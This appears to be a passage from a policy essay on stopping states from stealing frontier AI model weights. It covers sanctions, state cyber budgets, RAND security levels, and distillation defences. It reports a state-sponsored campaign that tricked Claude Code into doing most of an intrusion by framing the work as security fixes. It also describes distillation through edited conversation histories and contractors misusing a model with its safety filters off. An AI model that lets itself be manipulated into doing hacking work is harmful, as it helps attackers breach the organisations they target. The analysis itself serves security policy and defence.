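Sanctions may have more effect on the people who supply the broker. An American researcher who sells it an exploit now breaks the law even if they found the flaw honestly, and a foreign researcher risks being sanctioned too. If this made sellers ask for 50% more, the average price of the eight exploits would rise from about $162,000 to $243,000, which a state customer could easily pay. A larger effect would require many researchers to refuse to sell at any price.

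### Sanctions on Chinese companies

In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned two Chinese contractors. It accused Integrity Technology, a Beijing security company, of supporting the hacking group Flax Typhoon, and Sichuan Juxinhe of direct involvement in Salt Typhoon, the campaign that broke into American telephone networks. In March it sanctioned Shanghai Heiying and its owner, Zhou Shuai, whom it accused of selling stolen data. Britain sanctioned Integrity Technology and i-Soon that December.

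These companies work largely for Chinese customers, so they had few American assets to lose. The sanctions matter more to engineers who might want to work abroad and to contractors that hope to sell ordinary security products in Europe.

The closest precedent for stolen AI technology is the Ding case. ABC News and MLex reported in 2026 that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Ding, and that his own start-up was under sanctions for the theft. Sanctions on the start-up reach the business that would have used Google's files, while the criminal court could punish only Ding. But the start-up was young and small, and sanctioning a company that already sells a successful model worldwide would be a much harder test for both the government and the company.

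### After the distillation advisory

The US government has been slower to punish the companies that the September 2026 advisory accused of distillation. Existing law handles distillation badly. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) explains that prosecutors can rarely reach the people responsible because they are abroad, and that a developer suing over trade secrets would have to prove which of a rival's abilities came from the answers of the developer's own model.

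Before the advisory, the administration had already passed up a chance to act against DeepSeek. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) linked the delay to President Trump's meeting with Xi. In July the state newspaper China Daily ran the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat*.

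The advisory did not quickly change this. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, still urged the government to list the companies and to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create sanctions specifically for distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved that bill by July. In October, lawmakers from both parties introduced a milder bill that would have NIST write guidance on defending against distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

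Developers acted faster than Congress. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract reasoning, and prevented its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic also reduced suspected distillers' quotas, banned tens of thousands of accounts, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic said these changes cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90% to 99%.

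If each dollar buys a distiller between a tenth and a hundredth as much reasoning, the earlier campaign of 16 million exchanges would cost $4 million to $40 million instead of about $400,000 at list price, assuming the distiller wanted only reasoning. The higher figure is four times the budget of an OC4 operation, so a state might find stealing the weights cheaper. A distiller might also turn to another developer's models, which is why Anthropic asked its competitors to adopt similar defences.

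The Commerce Department then restricted the supply of chips. A rule in force since November 19 requires data centres outside China to get a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The chairman of the House committee on China praised it for closing a loophole (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

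These measures appear to be slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation, and that the chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. These claims come from unnamed sources, and a model of 3 trillion parameters could be late for ordinary reasons. Z.AI also still released a smaller model that week. Even so, this is better evidence of an effect than anyone has produced for the sanctions on Operation Zero.

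### Who has something to lose?

Suppose a stolen model is worth $500 million to whoever uses it. If the government identifies the user half the time and is confident enough to act in half of those cases, the chance of sanctions is 25%. If political concerns then stop it from acting in half of the cases where it is confident enough, the chance falls to 12.5%.

| User of the stolen model | Loss from sanctions | Expected loss at 25% | Expected loss at 12.5% |
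|---|---|---|---|
| Company with large sales abroad | $3 billion | $750 million | $375 million |
| Company that sells only at home | $200 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| Spy agency using the model in secret | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the first user should refuse the model, and only if it believes the government will act. Decisions like sparing DeepSeek in June therefore weaken the threat against the companies it could deter.

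A battery dispute shows how strong the threat of an import ban can be. In February 2021 the US International Trade Commission banned SK Innovation, a South Korean company, from importing certain batteries for ten years in a case over LG's trade secrets. SK was building a factory in the US state of Georgia to supply carmakers. Two months later it agreed to pay LG about $1.8 billion to settle.

A sanctioned company that sells only at home mainly loses access to foreign technology. That loss could be serious for a Chinese AI developer, as Moonshot's forecast suggests, and the $200 million in the table may be too low. But the November rule restricts every company based in China, whether or not it has stolen anything, and a company that has already lost its overseas chips has less reason to fear the Entity List. The government could restore some of the deterrent by granting licences only to companies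 that respect American developers' secrets.

Sanctions do little against a spy agency that runs a stolen model itself, because it has no customers, foreign bank accounts or public product to target. The government can sanction contractors that help the agency run the model, but they may be no easier to hurt than Integrity Technology. A state would not need to share the weights with any company to use them for secret hacking or weapons research.

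In a fourth case, a company publishes the stolen model, or one trained with stolen methods, as open weights. Sanctions could still stop the publisher from selling paid access, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The original developer would lose its lead over all its competitors at once. Publishing is risky for the company because investigators could compare its weights with the originals, but a state that wanted to damage American developers might pay it to take that risk.

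Congress is considering limits on who may use such models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would ban federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, Zhou reports. A Senate defence bill would also cover models substantially derived from the restricted ones, for example by distillation. Neither bill was law by mid-October. Both would reduce the publisher's American sales without affecting a hospital in Brazil that uses the model for free.

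### Do sanctions change what states do?

The most favourable case for sanctions is the 2015 US-China agreement, which followed a threat of sanctions, but Chinese break-ins were already falling by then. In August 2026, 19 months after the Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology, the FBI seized the domains of another Chinese hacking group, QTFY. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006, yet the FBI blames it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Sanctions may even encourage that kind of theft by leaving the country fewer legal ways to earn foreign money.

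These cases suggest that sanctions rarely make states give up a valuable kind of theft, though none of the cases shows how much hacking there would have been without sanctions.

Sanctions can still cause disruption, often through private companies. *Sanctions force CAs to revoke TLS certs in Iran, Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes how companies that issue the certificates websites need for secure connections revoked those of government bodies and essential services in sanctioned countries. This caused problems for government networks and banks in Russia and Iran, and presumably for innocent bank customers too.

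### Retaliation and mistakes

China can retaliate against sanctions. In September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much tighter controls on rare earth exports, and in November both governments suspended their measures for a year. If a listing meant to protect a $500 million model led to shortages that cost American manufacturers $1 billion, the United States would lose overall, though the AI developer would not.

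Sanctions for distillation could also hurt legitimate research, because distillation is a standard technique. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that critics of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act fear it relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a university that tested a model in a way its developer had forbidden might look like a thief. The critics want the law limited to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, with explicit protection for open-source and safety research.

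The government may also accuse the wrong company. If it sanctions ten companies and is 80% sure that each is guilty, it should expect two of them to be innocent. The evidence against a company will often come from a developer it competes with, as much of the public evidence on distillation did. 何 reports a proposal that the government publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation. This would let an innocent company respond to the evidence, but it could also show a guilty one how the government found out.

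## Does a higher cost limit what a rich state can do?

Sanctions have little effect on a spy agency that runs a stolen model in secret, so a developer has to discourage such an agency by making the model harder to steal. The richest states can pay whatever a theft costs, but a difficult theft also takes experienced teams and agents inside the company. A state needs years to acquire these, however much it spends, and it has to choose which targets to use them on.

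### What states spend

Most cyber budgets are secret, but RAND's 2024 report cites two American figures that have become public. The United States carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and the Pentagon budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Dividing the budget by the number of operations gives about $16 million per operation, not far from the $10 million RAND assumes for an OC4 operation. The comparison is very rough, because the figures are nine years apart and the $3.7 billion also covered the defense of military networks.

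The Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion for all its cyber work in 2025, up from about $9.6 billion in 2020. In July 2025 Congress separately set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations over roughly four years, which equals the budget RAND assigns to a single OC5 operation.

Stuxnet is the best-known case of states spending heavily on one target. Estimates of its cost range from $300 million to $1 billion, though neither the United States nor Israel has confirmed a figure. The malware used four Windows zero-days. Even at $500,000 each, they would have cost $2 million, less than 1% of the lowest estimate. Most of the money presumably went on learning how the plant at Natanz worked, building and testing the malware, and getting it into a site with no internet connection. Outside analysts think it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, or one for every $300,000 to $1 million spent.

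Hacking a weakly defended target costs far less. i-Soon's files, which leaked in February 2024, list a price of about $55,000 for hacking Vietnam's economy ministry. An OC4 budget would cover about 180 jobs at that price. The price may be lower than the cost of the work, because i-Soon could reuse its tools and look for other buyers. US prosecutors said the company sometimes broke into targets on its own initiative and then offered the data to Chinese agencies, and that it dealt with at least 43 of their bureaus.

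### Why states so often use simple methods

Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against telephone networks, relied largely on known vulnerabilities and stolen credentials. In August 2025 the US government and its allies reported that they had not seen the group use a zero-day. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment involved, found that the hackers had logged in with stolen credentials in all but one of the cases it investigated. In the other case, they had probably used a flaw that Cisco had fixed in 2018. The hackers stayed in one network for more than three years. Anne Neuberger, then a White House official, said that at one company a single administrator account had controlled over 100,000 routers.

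Better-defended companies have also left easy ways in for state hackers. In late 2023 Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had carried out the SolarWinds operation, got into Microsoft by trying common passwords on an old test account that lacked two-factor login. The hackers then read senior executives' email.

AI has made simple methods faster to use. Just Security describes a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers split the work into small tasks and persuaded Claude that it was helping to fix security flaws. They got into "a handful" of the targets. If that means five, they breached about one target in six.

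States may use simple methods because they are saving their zero-days for targets that need them, or because most targets are weak enough to break into without one. Either explanation fits Salt Typhoon. If a target closes the easy ways in, an agency with few zero-days will sometimes give up and go elsewhere, whereas one with plenty will start using them. A developer cannot find out which kind of agency it faces while it leaves the easy ways open.

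The evidence from harder targets is mixed. The Triangulation attackers used four zero-days on iPhones, and Chinese groups turned to zero-days in firewalls and gateways, which security software watches less closely than laptops. These attackers seem to have had exploits to spare. But the NSA built a system to keep its rarest exploits away from targets that might discover them, which it would have little reason to do if it could replace them easily. States probably have plenty of exploits for some products and few for others.

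The public record also exaggerates how often states use simple methods. Investigators know how to recognise the traces left by a reused password or a published flaw, but a good zero-day may leave none. Salt Typhoon's hackers had been inside some victims' networks for years before anyone looked, so an investigator who saw no zero-day could have missed one.

### What money cannot quickly buy

If the Pentagon had spent its entire $3.7 billion cyber operations budget for 2020 on OC5 operations, each costing $1 billion over four years, it could have paid for nearly 15 at once. At 1,000 people each, they would have needed almost 15,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The Cyber Mission Force, which carries out the Pentagon's cyber operations, had about 6,200 members, many of whom worked on defence. The NSA has its own hackers, but it could not have filled the gap without abandoning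 its other work.

A shortage of people already limits what agencies do with the access they have. According to The Washington Post's 2013 account of its leaked budget, the NSA's GENIE programme had a staff of 1,870 and in 2011 made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines it had infected, or about 12%. The agency responded by automating more of the work.

China has a larger workforce. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress in 2024 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all those staff worked only on China. Many of these hackers may do the kind of work i-Soon sold, which takes much less skill than an OC5 operation.

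AI is making skilled labour less scarce. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that AI lets adversaries work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits and a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

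AI saves labor for state attackers too. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the Chinese campaign of 2025. If AI does 80% of the work, the same team can run five times as many operations. The actual saving was smaller because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, and people had to check its results. It is probably smaller still against the best-defended targets, since GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. Even so, the shortage of experts is a weaker protection than it was in 2024, when RAND defined its attacker classes.

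AI cannot shorten the time it takes to place an agent inside a developer. If that takes four years, a state that wanted an agent in place by the end of 2026 had to choose one around the time ChatGPT came out. A state that started late has to recruit someone who already works there.

The last scarce resource is leaders' attention. A directive that President Obama signed in 2012, and that Snowden later leaked, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. Rules like this help keep sabotage on Stuxnet's scale rare. They do less to limit theft, because the directive was more lenient about quietly collecting information, and copying weights is one way to do that. A theft might need a leader's approval only for its riskiest steps, such as threatening an employee or breaking into a building.

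### A routine target and a top priority

How much these limits protect a developer depends on where it ranks among the state's targets.

| | Routine target | One of the state's top few priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to $10 million (OC4) | Up to $1 billion (OC5) |
| People | A team that moves on to other targets | Teams that study one company for years |
| Zero-days | Used if simpler methods fail and the risk of losing them is acceptable | Used whenever they help, including some made for this target |
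| Insiders | Whoever happens to be willing | Agents whom the state trained and placed in advance |
| After discovery | The state often tries somewhere else | The state comes back by another route |

Suppose a state can manage 100 OC4 operations and four OC5 operations, roughly in line with RAND's estimates, and ranks a developer 30th among its targets. The developer will face an OC4 operation. If its security can defeat that operation, the state will probably give up, because it won't use one of its four largest operations on its 30th-ranked target.

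If the developer ranks third among the state's targets, the state will mount an OC5 operation instead. Better security still hinders the state, which has to wait longer for the weights and drop the target that was fourth in line for an OC5 operation. The developer may gain a few years, which is longer than any model has stayed ahead of its rivals, but the state could be reading the developer's network by then.

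Nobody outside these governments knows where they rank frontier developers among their targets. The developers may be moving up, because they now hold unreleased models well ahead of their public ones, along with undisclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Anthropic added in its August 2026 risk report that the incentive to steal weights grows as developers close the other ways of using a model without its safeguards (summarised in ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). But open models a few months behind the best give most states a cheap alternative, so stealing a frontier model may be a top priority for only one or two states.

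### The case that no defence will hold

Pessimists point out that an attacker has to succeed only once and has many ways to try. Brundage rejects their conclusion but accepts much of their evidence. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office, and intruders have got so far into American infrastructure that just working out the extent will reportedly take years. AI developers are harder to protect than most organisations because they combine software, hardware and data from many suppliers and constantly change their systems, so a weakness can appear the day after an inspection.

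The pessimists also argue that extreme security could end a developer's lead without any theft. Guards can lock up a decades-old nuclear weapon without making it less useful, but AI research depends on people talking to each other, trying things and having access to the models. If security measures stopped that, the costs would be, in Brundage's words, "potentially infinite".

A more specific argument, made in online forums, is that a developer cannot protect a file in daily use for two years from a state that makes stealing it a top priority. Staff and customers need the model to run all the time, so the developer has to load its weights onto thousands of chips, often in several data centres that other companies own. Each copy and each software update gives the attacker another opportunity. If the state has a 10% chance of succeeding each month, the developer has only an 8% chance of keeping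 the weights secure for 24 months. For a 90% chance, the monthly risk has to be below about one in 230.

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. If each failure exposes the operation, and the state needs six months to prepare another, it gets four attempts in two years instead of 24. At the same 10% chance per attempt, the chance that the weights are not stolen in those two years is 66%. Detecting attacks well and making attackers lose their exploits therefore matter even if each defence has a fair chance of failing.

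The forum argument is strongest against a developer that expects its protection to last for years without improvement. It applies less to any particular model, because the model would be out of date after two years.

### The case for making theft expensive

Brundage replies that a developer does not have to protect everything. Keeping many algorithmic secrets from a state may be too expensive, but model weights are large files on machines whose connections the developer controls. Brundage had seen no argument that protecting the weights was impossible.

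On this view, most famous break-ins are poor evidence about how hard it would be to steal weights, because the hackers exploited a software flaw or tricked someone and seldom had to breach anything as secure as a vault. Brundage thinks developers could protect weights almost that well by fitting both ends of every cable with devices that allow only certain kinds of data to pass.

Brundage uses nuclear weapons as his example of security that works. Governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years protecting them while keeping them ready to use, so it makes more sense to build a bomb than to try to steal one. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a country notices when a bomb goes missing, while a developer may never learn that someone copied a file. Nobody is known to have stolen an American bomb, but Soviet spies did steal the design, which helped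 Moscow build its own. That fits Brundage's expectation that weights are easier to protect than ideas.

Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the rental prices used earlier. In RAND's classification, an OC4 attack costs at most $10 million, so theft is far cheaper than training if a developer can't stop OC4 attacks. If the developer can stop them, the state needs an OC5 attack, which at its full $1 billion would cost about seven times as much as the training run.

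If the OC5 operation gives a state lasting access and lets it copy ten models over several years, each copy costs $100 million, which is again less than training a model. At these prices, the developer has to find the intruder before the eighth copy to keep theft from becoming cheaper than training. The comparison does not apply to a state that cannot buy enough chips to train such a model, because it cannot recreate the model itself.

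Nevo's proposed national programme would start by stopping nearly everyone except the strongest states. It relies on states treating most thefts as routine and giving up when they meet good security, so it doesn't require proof that an OC5 operation can fail. If Chinese leaders made frontier models their top intelligence priority, the programme would not protect the weights from them until it reached SL5.

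Pessimists and optimists both accept that no developer could stop a top-priority operation today, and Brundage agrees that companies acting alone cannot afford to stop one. The two sides disagree about whether a state would mount such an operation against a frontier AI developer, and about how quickly defences can improve once governments share the cost.

### Deterrence instead of defence

Some people conclude that states must rely on threats where security is not enough. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, compare the situation with nuclear deterrence. They argue that if one state seemed about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs,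 and in the worst case bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none has a reason to race for dominance. The argument depends partly on large data centres being hard to hide and defend.

The proposal deters a bid for dominance much better than it deters theft. A rival can see a giant data centre from space, but may never notice that somebody has copied a model. A state that fears sabotage might even prefer theft, because stealing a model needs no conspicuous training project, although the state would still need plenty of chips to run it on a large scale. Rivals also expect each other to spy, so a threat to answer spying with force would be hard to believe.

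Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want developers to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom the threat of sabotage would not deter. This goal requires protection against attackers weaker than an OC5 operation, and it is close to the one Brundage and Nevo would pursue first.

Better security also weakens deterrence by sabotage, because a saboteur trying to corrupt a training run would use some of the same networks as a spy trying to steal weights. If a developer made its systems nearly impossible to enter, a frightened rival would have fewer ways to stop the project short of a physical attack. Developers' security is not yet strong enough for this problem to arise.

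### How secure the developers are now

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported a rating that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Faisal. Rosen, the former White House official, agreed on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had worked from outside.

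The rating is plausible. It is about where Thiergart placed most developers 19 months earlier. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, although it may rely on the same assessments.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report supports this too. The attackers that the company's strongest protections do not aim to stop include state programmes that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, and sophisticated insiders. The report defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which covers most of the employees an attacker would want to recruit. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders who act alone, so Anthropic was promising somewhat less than SL3.

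The August report still left the strongest attackers out of scope. It said the task was getting harder because Anthropic was adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and because its models were improving faster than its defences. According to ai.rud.is, the report lists ten controls on access to the weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by a second person, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The redactions may deny attackers useful information, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how strong the protection is.

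Incidents in 2026 suggest that people with few resources could still get some way into these companies. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI. There were three of them, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), fewer than the ten in an OC3 operation. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached private code during a security test. Code is usually less closely guarded than weights, though, so the test does not show that the same team could have stolen a model.

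The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a narrower lapse at Anthropic, in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use its models. For about two weeks they could also use Mythos Preview, which the company was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off their access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights.

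According to Mehta, Rosen thinks that stopping a state would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information.

### Could anyone test which side is right?

As long as developers are near SL3, a theft would tell us little about whether the pessimists or the optimists are right. Suppose someone thinks the two sides are equally likely to be right. Suppose also that pessimists expect a top-priority operation against an SL3 developer to succeed 95% of the time, while optimists expect 90%, because SL3 was never meant to stop such an operation. If a theft of this kind came to light, the chance that the pessimists were right would rise only from 50% to 51%. If the developer had been at SL5, and pessimists had expected a 90% success rate and optimists 30%, it would rise to 75%.

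The absence of a known theft is even weaker evidence, because under either view a spy agency would try to keep its success secret. If only one theft in five became public, pessimists would expect to hear of no theft 81% of the time after a top-priority operation against an SL3 developer, and optimists 82% of the time.

The more modest claim, that a developer can stop a state's routine operations, is easier to test. A developer that reached SL4 could hire 100 people to attack it for a year with a budget of $10 million, the scale of an OC4 operation. The attackers would need inside access, so that the company could not dismiss the result as it dismissed RAND's assessment. They would also have to report the time and money each step took, because a failed attempt is weak evidence of security if they ran out of time one step from the weights. One such test would use most of the roughly $10 million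 that the Frontier Model Forum has set aside for AI security research in nearly three years.
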